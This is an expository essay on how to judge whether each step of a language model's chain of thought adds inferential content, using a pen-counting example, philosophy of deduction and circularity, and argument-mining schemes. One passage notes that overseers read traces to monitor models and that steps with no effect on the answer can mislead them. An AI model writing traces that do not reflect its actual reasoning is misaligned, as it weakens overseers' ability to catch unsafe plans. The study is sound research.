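# Measuring whether each step of a chain of thought adds inferential content

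## What would it mean for a reasoning step to add something?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Before it answers a question, it often writes out its reasoning. Researchers call everything between the question and the final answer a chain of thought, or a trace for short. A step is one unit of a trace, usually a sentence or a clause. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluation, gives one reason why traces help. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it struggles to solve a problem in one go if the solution gets longer as the problem gets harder. If it writes down partial results and reads them back, it can spread the work over as many tokens as the problem needs.

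Some of what models write does this kind of work, and some only looks as if it did. Traces repeat the question, make the same point twice, remark on facts that play no further part, and now and then argue in a circle. Take a small problem. Pens come in boxes of 12; Ana buys 5 boxes and gives away 18 pens; how many are left? Suppose a model writes:

1. Ana has 5 boxes with 12 pens in each.
2. So she has 5 × 12 = 60.
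3. 60 is divisible by 4.
4. In other words, her boxes hold sixty pens.
5. 60 − 18 = 42 are left.
6. Check: 42 + 18 = 60.
7. Since 42 are left, she gave away 18 of 60, so 42 are left.
8. The answer is 42.

The multiplication in step 2 and the subtraction in step 5 solve the problem. Steps 1 and 4 are restatements, which repeat or paraphrase the question or an earlier step. Step 1 repeats the question, and step 4 repeats step 2 with the number spelled out. Step 3 is an unused step because nothing that leads to the answer depends on it. An unused step can be true or false. Step 3 is true but irrelevant, so it is also padding, a looser term for text that advances nothing, such as filler or one move split needlessly over several lines. Step 7 is a circular step, one whose support depends on the claim it is meant to support. It gives "42 are left" as a reason for "42 are left". Step 8 repeats the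 result of step 5, but it is where the model gives the answer the question asked for.

Step 6 is harder to classify. It is a check, and the answer would stand without it. But it is not circular, because 42 + 18 = 60 is true regardless of what anyone believes about Ana, and the check would have caught a mistake in the subtraction. It would not have caught a mistake in the multiplication. If step 2 had been 5 × 12 = 50, step 5 would have given 32, and the check would still have passed because 32 + 18 = 50.

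The umbrella term for restatements, unused steps, padding and circular steps is non-contributing step. Two practical concerns make such steps worth finding. People read traces to monitor models, looking for signs of unsafe plans or of a wrong route to a right answer, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, warn that a step with no effect on the answer can mislead them; by their measure over 30% of the steps that one large model, Kimi-K2.6, writes on competition math have next to none. Length also costs money and time. The same researchers took a smaller model's traces, deleted the half of the steps with the least effect, and trained the model on what remained. On held-out competition problems its output shrank from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy steady at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but about 66% is what remains; the saving is a third.)

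A correct answer also doesn't show that the steps before it are sound. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), cites a benchmark in which 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems had faulty traces.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Scoring a step requires a way to divide the trace into steps, and researchers have not agreed on one. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping traces early, lists four methods: splitting by token or sentence, splitting by paragraph, splitting at special markers that appear as the model writes, and asking a model to divide the text. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work splits by paragraph, with a boundary at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) does the same and acknowledges that explicit validation of this choice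 is limited. As indirect support, it notes that people who graded a large set of math solutions worked with steps on separate lines, and that the breaks often fell where a reader would see a new subgoal.

Line breaks depend on layout, though. Splitting at them breaks a sentence that runs over several lines into fragments, as *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points out, and lumps separate steps together when one line holds several sentences. Layout habits also come from training data, so the size of a "step" can vary between models. A second model can split the trace instead, but it may split the same trace differently on another run or change the wording. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces* prevents the rewording by having a program first split the text at every sentence end and line break, so that the model only decides which of those boundaries to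 keep. *StepWiser* (2025) has a model split by purpose, so that each chunk should serve one objective, such as setting up an equation, and a new chunk begins when the purpose changes.

One of the few numerical checks on how a trace is divided into steps comes from *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Its program cuts traces at transition words and merges very short spans. On 545 traces about graduate-level science questions, with about 62 units each, 91.5% of the program's units matched those drawn by a language model, GPT-5 Mini. Nearly all the rest combined units that GPT-5 Mini had separated. The agreement is good, but the comparison included no human reader. Sometimes limits on computation determine the size of a step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts at blank lines and then merges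 neighbors until no trace has more than 100 steps, so a step in a 250-paragraph trace is two or three paragraphs long.

The pen trace shows how much the result can depend on how a trace is split into steps. If steps 2, 3 and 4 are on one line, splitting by paragraph merges them into a single step that plainly contributes, and the idle remark and the restatement are no longer counted separately. Splitting at every clause divides step 7 into three pieces, none of which is circular by itself. A figure for how much of a trace adds nothing therefore means little unless the splitting method is reported with it.

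### The puzzle about deduction

However we divide the trace, the multiplication and the subtraction seem to be the parts that make progress toward the answer. It is hard to say what they add, because the numbers in the question already determine the answer. According to an old argument, this means that no valid inference ever adds anything.

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that the syllogism begs the question. Take the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. Nobody can be sure that all men are mortal while still in doubt about Socrates, so the general premise presupposes the conclusion. Mill held that the real inference runs from the people who have died to the one who has not, and that the general statement only records what those earlier cases warrant. Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle’s Method for Discovering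 Syllogisms*, finds a version of this worry in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

Twentieth-century theories of information made precise the charge that deduction adds no information. As *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) explains, a statement P carries more information the less probable it is, and the amount in bits is −log₂ Pr(P). A statement that is certain has probability 1, so it carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A conclusion Q follows from premises P₁, …, Pₙ exactly when "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then Q" is a logical truth. Logical truths cannot be false, so they have probability 1, and the step from premises to conclusion yields 0 bits.

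Counting possibilities gives the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) uses an example from the logician Johan van Benthem, in which a waiter brings a soda and an espresso to a table of two. When one guest claims the soda, the waiter can rule out one of the two possible arrangements. Inferring that the espresso goes to the other guest doesn't rule out any more.

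This account handles the pens example badly. The question allows only one number of pens, so it gives all eight steps 0 bits. The subtraction in step 5 scores the same as the remark about divisibility, the restatements and the circle.

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction". If logic has no content, he wrote, any clever freshman could ask "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" The philosopher Carl Hempel had already answered that a conclusion can be psychologically new because we had not noticed that we were committed to it. Hintikka objected that this turned mathematics into "some sort of intellectual psycho-analysis", in which novelty depends on the accidents of a person's history. He proposed instead to separate depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which it sometimes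 increases. But his measure still gives 0 for every inference in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") and for many inferences beyond it.

D'Agostino and Floridi reply using propositional logic, which had seemed trivial because a mechanical procedure can test any inference in it by checking every combination of true and false. But the number of combinations doubles with each new basic statement, and computer scientists strongly suspect that no procedure is fast in all cases. The premises may then "contain" a conclusion that nobody could extract from them in practice, and it is odd to call such a conclusion information one already has. So D'Agostino and Floridi ask what a reasoner with limited means can extract, and they grade inferences by how much the reasoner has to suppose.

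Suppose a reasoner knows that P or Q holds, that P implies R, and that Q implies R. Without knowing which of P and Q holds, the reasoner can reach R only by supposing something. If P is true, R follows; if P is false, Q must be true, and R follows again. D'Agostino and Floridi call such suppositions "virtual information" because the premises do not contain them. Reasoning at depth 0 allows no suppositions, depth 1 allows them but not inside one another, depth 2 allows one inside another, and so on. R is therefore new information at depth 0 but not at depth 1. At any fixed depth k, a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows in time of order n²ᵏ⁺², where n is the size of the problem. With no limit on k, the hierarchy covers all of classical propositional logic. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) extends the idea to degrees of belief. A reasoner of limited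 depth may give "A or B" a value above or below the sum of the values for A and B, even when A and B are incompatible events.

The hierarchy covers only propositional logic, so it doesn't give a number for multiplying 5 by 12. But its principle that the information in an inference is relative to the resources of whoever receives it also applies to traces. The product of 5 and 12 may be uninformative to an adult and the main difficulty for a child. This resembles Hempel's psychological novelty, but D'Agostino and Floridi fix the resources in advance, so whether an inference exceeds them can be calculated without knowing any particular person's history.

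The same puzzle arises in machine learning. According to classical theory, a deterministic computation cannot meaningfully increase information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength by learning only from the rules and its own games. By the classical account, it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues, too, resolve the puzzle by limiting the observer's computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure such an observer can learn from a body of data. It is deliberately not tied to any task, so it cannot score a step by how useful it is for reaching a particular answer.

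The scandal depends on two premises, that a valid argument has no new conclusion and that an argument without a new conclusion is useless. Hempel and Hintikka both deny the first, while Duncombe challenges the second. On Duncombe's reading, Aristotle would deny it because he teaches a method that begins with the conclusion and looks for premises. To argue that every biologist is a scholar, the arguer lists what all biologists are (rational, human, scientists) and who is always a scholar (geneticists, physicists, scientists), then uses the term on both lists, "scientist", to link the two. The arguer already had the conclusion but still benefits from having the argument. The check in step 6 of the pen trace is useful in a similar way, because it tests the subtraction even though it establishes nothing new about the pens. A measure that rewarded only new conclusions would give no credit to any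 check.

### Three questions that are often run together

A step can add something by supporting the conclusion as an argument, and whether it does depends only on the statements themselves. A support relation links two statements when one is a reason for the other. An argument graph shows statements as points and support relations as arrows. In the graph of the pen trace, an arrow runs from step 2 to step 5 and another from step 5 to step 8. No arrow leaves step 3, and the arrow in step 7 loops back to where it started. Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with such a loop, but it can be found without running a model.

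A step can add something by making the answer easier for some reader to reach. Information gain measures this as the rise in the log-probability that the reader assigns to the answer once the step is there. If a reader gives 42 a probability of one in eight before step 2 and one in two after it, the gain is 2 bits. A reader who can do the multiplication in step 2 at a glance gains nothing. Readers differ particularly on obvious steps. For example, Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset marks as necessary to an explanation and another as unnecessary.

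A step's causal contribution is the change in the model's own answer when someone alters the step, removes it, or cuts the trace off. It measures whether the model uses the step it wrote. A model might have determined its answer, 42, before writing any steps. The multiplication and subtraction would then still make a sound argument and help a reader, but they would contribute nothing to the model's answer. A false step can contribute a great deal. If the model writes 5 × 12 = 50 and therefore answers 32, the error determined the answer. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues score only the size of the effect and ignore its direction.

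The field's terms make these questions easy to confuse. Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" most often means that a step is consistent with the question and the steps before it, but other researchers use the word for a trace that accurately represents the model's internal process. By one common definition, a step is redundant if "removing the step does not affect the reasoning process", but this could refer to either the written argument or the model's computation. Steps are called irrelevant if they are unrelated to the topic or task. Step 3 probably wouldn't count as irrelevant, since it is about the same 60 as the rest of the example.

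Whether step 7 adds anything depends heavily on the definition used. It has no value as an argument. It gives a large information gain to a reader who has seen only the question, because it reveals the answer, but almost none to a reader who has just read step 5. Reading the trace can't show whether the model relied on step 7 when it wrote step 8. That requires changing step 7 and checking whether the answer changes.

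## How does informal logic separate support from circularity?

In step 7 of the pen trace, the premise and the conclusion are both "42 are left". The step is formally valid, because its conclusion cannot be false if its premise is true. Informal logic, the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language, requires more than validity. It became a separate field in the 1970s, largely through Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair at the University of Windsor in Ontario. Their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) replaced the ideal of a sound argument (a valid one with true premises) with that of a cogent one.

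### Three tests for a premise

The premises of a cogent argument are relevant, sufficient and acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains that a premise is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support. Premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion, and acceptable if they are true or otherwise reasonable to start from. Splitting validity into relevance and sufficiency lets a critic say that a premise gives some support but not enough. Johnson and Blair define acceptability relative to an audience. They illustrate relevance and sufficiency with examples but never define them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*.

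Step 2, which puts the number of pens at 60, is relevant to the subtraction in step 5, 60 − 18 = 42, but is sufficient for it only when combined with the fact from the question that Ana gave away 18. Step 3, which says that 60 is divisible by 4, is acceptable but irrelevant to the answer of 42. If step 2 had said 5 × 12 = 50, it would have been relevant to an answer of 32 and, together with the 18, sufficient for it, but it would not have been acceptable.

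Step 4 passes all three tests. "Her boxes hold sixty pens" supports the subtraction exactly as well as step 2 does, because it is the same claim. The tests compare a premise with the conclusion but never with the other premises, so they cannot detect repetition. Informal logicians handle repetition before applying the tests, when they "standardize" an argument by listing its premises and conclusions, supplying unstated assumptions, and discarding repetition and digressions as "noise", meaning whatever plays no role in the reasoning. For measuring padding, the decisive judgement is therefore which steps are noise, and the three tests don't help with it.

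Step 7 nearly passes as well. Its premise and conclusion are both "42 are left", so no premise could be more relevant or sufficient. The fault must lie in acceptability, and Johnson and Blair do class begging the question as a problem with a premise. But a reader who followed step 5 already accepts that 42 are left, so for that reader step 7 passes the acceptability test too. Detecting the circularity requires asking why the reader accepts the premise. After thirty years of criticism, Blair revisited the three criteria in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* and kept them only "in much-modified roles".

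### Taking a premise away

*Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) also distinguishes the ways premises can be arranged. Support is serial when a premise supports a claim that then supports another, as step 2 leads to step 5 and step 5 to step 8. It is linked when several premises support a claim together, as the 60 pens and the 18 given away do for 42. It is convergent when each premise supports the claim separately. In a stock example from Stephen Thomas, who introduced the distinction between linked and convergent support, three premises separately support the claim that a man has been swimming: his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down and he is wearing goggles. The difference matters to a critic because, as Vorobej notes, linked arguments are especially vulnerable to an attack on one premise.

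One can tell linked from convergent support by removing a premise and seeing how much support the conclusion keeps. Douglas Walton collected five versions of this test. In the first four, one either supposes that the premise is false or suspends it, treating it as neither known to be true nor known to be false. The argument then counts as linked if the conclusion loses all its support or, in the weaker versions, if the remaining support is insufficient. In the fifth, the argument is linked if the premises are much stronger together than separately.

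The versions can give different results even for the pens example. If we suspend the 18, the 60 alone is plainly insufficient for 42, but it does rule out every answer above 60, which someone might call a little support. The swimmer example is harder. Thomas himself called an argument linked if removing a premise weakened it at all. A wet suit and plastered hair make a better case together than either does alone, so they are linked by Thomas's rule, though most analysts would disagree. Robert Yanal changed "weaker" to "much weaker", which gives the expected answer but doesn't specify how much weaker the argument must become.

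Yu and Zenker raise a deeper objection, that analysts treat the same premise inconsistently. When the wet suit appears beside the plastered hair, analysts call the argument convergent because they take the wet suit to be enough by itself to show that he has been swimming. When it appears beside the premise that a wet suit implies swimming, they call the argument linked because they take the wet suit not to be enough by itself. The inconsistency remains even if the wet suit was only enough in the first case because readers silently added the rule about wet suits, since they could add it in the second case too, and the linked argument would then become convergent. Whether plastered hair is enough also depends on whether the analyst thinks of showers. The test requires analysts to judge how strong an argument is, although diagramming was supposed to come before such judgements.

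Freeman (2024) tests whether each premise is relevant by itself, and has replied to their charge that this test also depends on strength. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) suggests that for some arguments there may be no fact about whether they are linked or convergent. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, still finds the distinction hard to apply to real cases.

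Taking a premise away from a trace is also ambiguous, because it can mean deleting a sentence or doubting a claim. In the pen trace, steps 2 and 4 both state that there are 60 pens, so deleting either one still leaves the subtraction with its 60. Each step therefore looks dispensable, and a careless diagram would show two independent reasons where the trace has one reason written twice. Doubting that there are 60 pens undermines both sentences, and the answer loses its support. Step 3 can be deleted or doubted without affecting the answer. Doubting a claim therefore distinguishes a restatement from an unused step, which deleting a sentence does not.

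The subtraction and the check in step 6 both rely on the 60, so doubt about the multiplication undermines both. The check therefore only appears to be a second, convergent line of support for 42.

### Rival accounts of begging the question

To beg the question is to assume what one set out to prove. Aristotle's definition of deduction rules this out, because it requires a deduction to lead to something other than its premises. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century logician, gave a classic example: unlimited free speech must be good for the state, because it serves the community's interest that everyone may express their opinions without restriction. The premise restates the conclusion in other words, which is enough to make the argument circular on the equivalence view. According to *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006), Robert Hoffman went further and held that such a passage is an assertion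 rather than a real argument.

A judge who holds the equivalence view needs only the text and a decision about when two sentences make the same claim. Step 7 is circular because it starts and ends with the same words. Step 4 repeats step 2 but isn't circular, because "in other words" introduces a paraphrase rather than an inference. If the model had written "her boxes hold sixty pens, since she has 60", the restatement would have been circular.

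Step 6 is a hard case for this view. The equations 42 + 18 = 60 and 60 − 18 = 42 express one relation among three numbers, and if that makes them the same claim, the check begs the question. Equivalence also cannot mean that neither claim could be true without the other, because all truths of arithmetic would then be equivalent. The view works only if it defines equivalence as sameness of meaning, narrowly understood, and under that definition the check does not beg the question.

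The equivalence view also misses some plain circles. Descartes described people who trust the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe in God because the Bible tells them to. These are two different claims, and neither paraphrases the other. On the dependence view, the fault is that one could accept the premise only by already accepting the conclusion. John Biro's example is a valid argument about a committee: all its members are old Etonians, Fortesque is a member, so Fortesque is an old Etonian. If the only way to establish the general premise is to check each member's school, one must check Fortesque's first. If a bylaw admits only old Etonians, the same argument is in order. Biro and Harvey Siegel conclude that the premises of a serious argument must be knowable independently of the conclusion. (They have an answer here to Mill's complaint about Socrates, because one can infer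 that all men are mortal from what one knows of animals in general.)

Biro and Siegel ask how anyone could know a premise, while David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong ask how a particular person came to believe it. For Sanford and Sinnott-Armstrong, an argument begs the question if the person's belief in a premise depends on the conclusion or on the reasons for believing the conclusion. In *Begging the Question*, Sanford grants that Hoffman's cases are faulty in all circumstances, but notes that people usually make the charge based on the beliefs of the person addressed.

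The check in step 6 passes Biro and Siegel's test because anyone can find that 42 + 18 = 60 by adding, without relying on the subtraction. Whether it meets Sanford's standard depends on what the reasoner did. Someone who got 42 + 18 = 60 merely by rearranging 60 − 18 = 42 has checked nothing, even though the written step is the same as if they had added.

Step 7 contains a sound argument. The full step is: since 42 are left, she gave away 18 of 60, so 42 are left. The middle claim does not need the opening one, because the 18 comes from the question and the 60 from step 2. Without "since 42 are left", the step repeats the earlier subtraction, which makes it a restatement rather than a circular argument. The reasoning was therefore circular only if the reasoner took the middle claim from "since 42 are left" rather than from the question and step 2.

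Walton (1994), in *Begging the question as a pragmatic fallacy*, argued that one can properly evaluate a charge of begging the question only in a context of dialogue. *Epistemic and Dialectical Models* traces both this account and the dependence account back to Aristotle. On the dialectical view, an arguer who has the burden of proof begs the question by asking the other side to grant the disputed point. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not that execution is murder. The argument "Capital punishment is murder, so it is wrong" then uses a premise that the other side has not granted. The arguer may have excellent independent reasons for that premise, but has not given them. *Pathological Circularity* starts from the observation that all good arguments are weakly circular and reaches a similar conclusion, that the fault is relying on an assumption the audience cannot accept without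 more argument.

On this view, whether a step begs the question depends on the reader. Step 7 adds nothing for a reader who has accepted step 5, and so already granted that 42 are left, but it doesn't beg the question unless the reader doubts the subtraction. Step 4 is likewise harmless after step 2 but useless as an answer to someone who disputes the multiplication. Step 6 is the right reply to someone who doubts the subtraction but can add.

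### What is the argument for?

A trace may not be addressed to anyone. In *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, Hazlett (2006) agrees with several other philosophers that reasoning can be permissible even when the reasoner could not present it to anyone as an argument without begging the question. If so, whether a trace is faulty depends on its purpose, because the same trace can be acceptable as reasoning and faulty as an explanation to a user.

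Frank Jackson distinguished two purposes of arguing, which Davies calls teasing out and convincing in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*. Teasing out means drawing a conclusion from what one already accepts, and Davies matches it with the project of deciding what to believe. He matches convincing with the project of settling a question that is in doubt. An argument can suit one project but not the other. Sinnott-Armstrong also separates an argument from the use someone makes of it.

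This division fits the pen trace. The multiplication and the subtraction derive the answer from the question. The check addresses doubt about the answer, even when the model is checking its own work. The check could also fail, which would be a reason to distrust step 5; *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) discusses the philosopher Wilson's point that some arguments serve to undermine confidence in a claim rather than prove one. Step 7 serves neither of Jackson's purposes.

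### Arguments that pass nothing on

Crispin Wright and Martin Davies approached circularity through warrant, the justification a person has for a claim. Wright (2012) recalls in *Replies Part IV* that philosophers used to assume a valid deduction always transmits the warrant for its premises to its conclusion, if the reasoner sees that it is valid. They equated this with closure, the principle that whoever has warrant for some premises and knows what follows from them has warrant for that too. But closure is weaker, because it allows the warrant for the conclusion to come from somewhere else. An inference transmits warrant only if the reasoner has warrant for the conclusion because of that inference.

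The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) illustrates the difference with Wright's example of indistinguishable twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. Someone sees a girl who looks just like Jessica, infers that she is Jessica, and concludes that she is not Jocelyn. The girl's looks are evidence that she is Jessica only for someone who already has a reason to rule out Jocelyn, so the argument cannot provide that reason. If the evidence is instead a passport in Jessica's name, the argument can provide it, even though the premise (she is Jessica) and the conclusion (she is not Jocelyn) are the same.

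Davies describes another failure, indirectness, in which the evidence supports the conclusion without relying on the premise. For example, someone sees a player kick the ball between the posts, infers that he has scored, and from that infers that a soccer game is going on. An offside flag would cancel the goal but would not weaken the evidence that a game is going on. A model's reasoning would be indirect in the same way if it inferred from "42 are left" that Ana had some pens to begin with, since that follows from the question even if the subtraction is wrong.

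Judged by transmission, the inference adds nothing in either step 4 or step 7. Whatever warrants "60" also warrants "sixty", and whatever warrants "42 are left" does so without any inference from that claim to itself. Under the accounts of begging the question, by contrast, step 4 did not count as circular because it offers no reason for anything.

A check can give independent support to a conclusion already reached. The encyclopedia describes a train passenger who sees the sign for Newcastle, and so knows that the train is not yet in Edinburgh, and then hears from the ticket controller that it is not yet in Scotland. The controller's statement is a second, independent justification because it would have been enough even for someone who had missed the sign. Step 6 meets the same condition, since someone who had never done the subtraction could add 42 and 18, get 60, and conclude that 60 −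 18 = 42. The condition fails if the reasoner wrote "= 60" because a check should give 60. The written sum then has the same problem as the twin's face, because it is evidence only for someone who already trusts the subtraction.

Philosophers disagree about which arguments transmit warrant from their premises to their conclusions. G. E. Moore argued from "here is a hand" to the existence of a material world. Wright holds that visual experience supports "here is a hand" only if one has independent warrant for a material world, so the argument transmits no warrant to its conclusion. James Pryor replies that the experience justifies the premise directly and the argument does transmit warrant, but that it cannot persuade a sceptic, who will distrust the experience. Such an argument justifies its conclusion but cannot resolve doubt about it, by the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's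 *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*. Most contributors now treat justifying a conclusion and resolving doubt about it as different properties, because the power to resolve doubt varies with the audience. Beebee (2001), in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, argues against Davies that we can explain why arguments like Moore's are unconvincing without any principle that limits the transfer of warrant.

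### What could count as a model's grounds?

Only the equivalence view lets a critic use an argument's wording alone to judge whether it is circular. The dialectical view also requires a record of what the other party has granted, which a written conversation partly provides. For Biro and Siegel, the critic must know how people could find out whether the premise is true, which depends on facts about the world, such as whether there is a bylaw. The accounts of Sanford, Sinnott-Armstrong, Wright and Davies all require some knowledge of the reasoner's grounds.

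Epistemologists distinguish between having good grounds for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief because of those grounds (doxastic justification). A juror who has heard conclusive evidence of guilt, but votes to convict because of the defendant's face, has good grounds but does not use them. Both notions have counterparts in language models, whether or not models have beliefs. The grounds available to a model at a given step are whatever in the question and the earlier steps supports that step, and a reader can look for these in the text. The grounds the model uses are whatever in that text or its training actually led it to write the step. These may differ from the reason it writes down, and finding them takes experiments like those that measure causal contribution.

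In step 7, the question and step 2 give good grounds for "she gave away 18 of 60". If the model used those grounds, it made a sound inference but worded it circularly. If it relied on "42 are left", the inference itself is circular. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen held that an argument can still be reasonable in a human version of this case, where the person addressed has independent reasons for the premises but does not reason from them. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) rejects the claim that such an argument can yield a reasonable belief in its conclusion.

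Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, used "begging the question" as a label for faulty reasoning by models that are now several generations old. In their example, a model has to say who "she" is in the sentence "The analyst walked to the cashier because she needed to make a deposit." The model answered that "she" is the analyst because the analyst had a deposit to make. Liu and colleagues object that this reason assumes the answer. On the equivalence view they are right, because saying who needed to make the deposit is the same as saying who "she" is in this sentence.

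They may be wrong on the dependence view. Anyone who knows that customers make deposits and cashiers take them can work out who had the deposit before deciding what the pronoun refers to. This common knowledge serves the same purpose as the committee's bylaw. The model did not write it down, and we can't tell from its answer alone whether the model used it.

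## How is a reasoning trace analysed as an argument?

Argument mining, a branch of computational linguistics, uses programs to turn a text into an argument graph, in which arrows run from reasons to the claims they support. A reader can follow the arrows back from a reasoning trace's final answer to find the written steps that support it. These steps may not be the ones that produced the model's answer.

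### From an essay to a graph

*ArgBench* (2026) lists the traditional stages of this analysis. A program first picks out the argument units, the stretches of text that have some function in an argument. It then classifies each unit, for instance as a claim or a premise. Next it decides which pairs of units belong to the same argument, and finally what relation holds between them, usually support or attack.

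Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, applied a scheme of this kind to 402 essays that students had posted on an internet forum for feedback. The top level of the scheme is the major claim, which is the writer's standpoint on the topic. Claims support or attack the major claim, and premises support or attack a claim or another premise. Stab and Gurevych illustrate this with an essay they wrote themselves, which argues that cloning is an important technology for humankind. One claim supports this major claim by saying that cloning will help people who need organ transplants. A premise supports that claim by saying that cloned organs will match the patient, and a second premise supports the first by saying that doctors can raise the organs from the patient's own stem cells. Another claim, that armies could misuse cloning, attacks the major claim,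 and a premise that such misuse is very unlikely attacks that claim.

Background and repetition both add nothing to an argument, but this scheme labels only the repetition. The cloning essay opens by describing the public debate, and those sentences get no label because they play no part in the argument. When the conclusion repeats that cloning benefits humanity, the scheme labels the repetition "major claim" again. The 402 essays contain 751 major claims, nearly two each, so restating the main point is normal in this genre.

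Stab and Gurevych label only what the writer wrote. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, add a stage in which a language model supplies unstated premises. In their example, a teacher will have to pass every student because the college's board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The model adds the premises that a board with this wish will take measures to prevent failures and that the teacher has to follow the board's directives. The pen trace has a similar gap, because 42 is right only if Ana has no pens outside the boxes. Pirozelli and colleagues admit that the stage can also produce premises too trivial to state. According to *GroundWork* (2026), language models now both extract an argument's structure and reconstruct what the text leaves out, with less task-specific modeling than the older pipelines needed.

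### Why traces need a different scheme

The essay graph is a tree, in which every premise points to exactly one other unit. Stab and Gurevych argue that this suits essays because a writer starts from a standpoint, collects claims for it and then finds premises for each claim. A premise therefore rarely supports two conclusions, and circular arguments are unlikely. But a model often reaches its conclusion as it writes, and it reuses earlier results. In the pen trace, the 60 from step 2 leads to both the remark about divisibility and the subtraction, and a tree cannot represent both links.

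In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give two more reasons. Traces are full of verification, which essays rarely contain. An organized text also often puts a claim before its reasons, whereas a model that writes one token after another can build only on what it has already written. They also considered Rhetorical Structure Theory, a method for ordinary prose that links neighboring stretches of text by relations such as cause and elaboration. It doesn't allow links to cross, so they would have had to delete about 42.6% of the links in their traces to use it.

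Planning and backtracking are also hard to label with a scheme made for essays. "Let me double-check" is neither a claim nor a premise. If a model writes 5 × 12 = 50 and then corrects it to 60, the scheme could record the correction as an attack on the earlier claim. But an essayist mentions an opposing view in order to answer it, whereas the 50 is an error that the model drops.

Lee and colleagues therefore built a scheme for traces. A step is usually a sentence, but they split sentences whose clauses serve different purposes, such as "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Each step gets one of eight types. A planning step sets out what comes next, a fact comes from the model's general knowledge, and a reasoning step derives something new from earlier steps. Restatement is a separate type. An assumption is a premise marked as possibly false, an example illustrates a general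 idea, a reflection comments on earlier steps ("This is confusing"), and a conclusion gives an intermediate or final answer. There are also fourteen types of link, each running from an earlier step to a later one.

| What the link records | Link types |
|---|---|
| How a step comes from earlier ones | *infer* (premise to result), *execute* (plan to the step that carries it out), *restate* (original to repetition), *elaborate-fact* (general fact to a more specific one), *exemplify* (idea to example) |
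| How the plan develops | *proceed* (whatever motivates a plan to the plan), *verify* (a step to the plan to check it), *decompose* (plan to a part of it), *backtrack* (plan to its replacement) |
| Comments on a step | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain* |
| Agreement between distant steps | *support* (a step to a later one that reaches the same statement independently), *attack* (a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it) |

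The link called *infer* corresponds to a support relation, while *support* is used only for two separate derivations that agree.

In the pen trace, steps 1 and 4 are restatements, steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 are reasoning, and step 8 is a conclusion. Step 6, the check, has an *infer* link from step 5, which gives the 42 it uses, and arguably a *support* link from step 2, because both steps arrive at 60. Step 7 is hard to classify because none of the types or links represents circularity, but it would probably be labelled "reasoning" because it contains the word "so".

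### Choosing the premises

In a long trace, a step has many candidate premises. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so the step can't be verified if any of them is removed. In the paper's method, PARC, a language model either picks the whole set at once or considers the earlier steps one at a time. The second approach can produce a set that isn't minimal. For example, steps 2 and 4 would both count as premises of the subtraction, which needs only one of them.

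PARC is meant to find errors. When a model checks each step against only its premises instead of the whole trace, it identifies errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately. The links between steps and premises also distinguish a faulty step from an "accumulation error", a step that follows correctly from a faulty premise. If step 2 read 5 × 12 = 50, then 50 − 18 = 32 would be an accumulation error.

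Lee and colleagues adopt PARC's definition of premises and add a rule for repetitions. If one earlier step restates another, the inference link starts from the original. Step 5 therefore rests on step 2, and no link starts from step 4.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), analyses claims instead of sentences. Its traces come from grid puzzles such as Sudoku, where a program can check whether a given cell contains a 9. One language model extracts the claims. For each distinct claim, a second model looks for a single rule application that derives it from earlier claims. If there is none, the claim counts as stated without derivation. If the rule needs a premise that the trace never mentions, a placeholder marks the gap. For measurements on the graph, the method merges repeated claims into their first occurrence, which PARC does not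 do.

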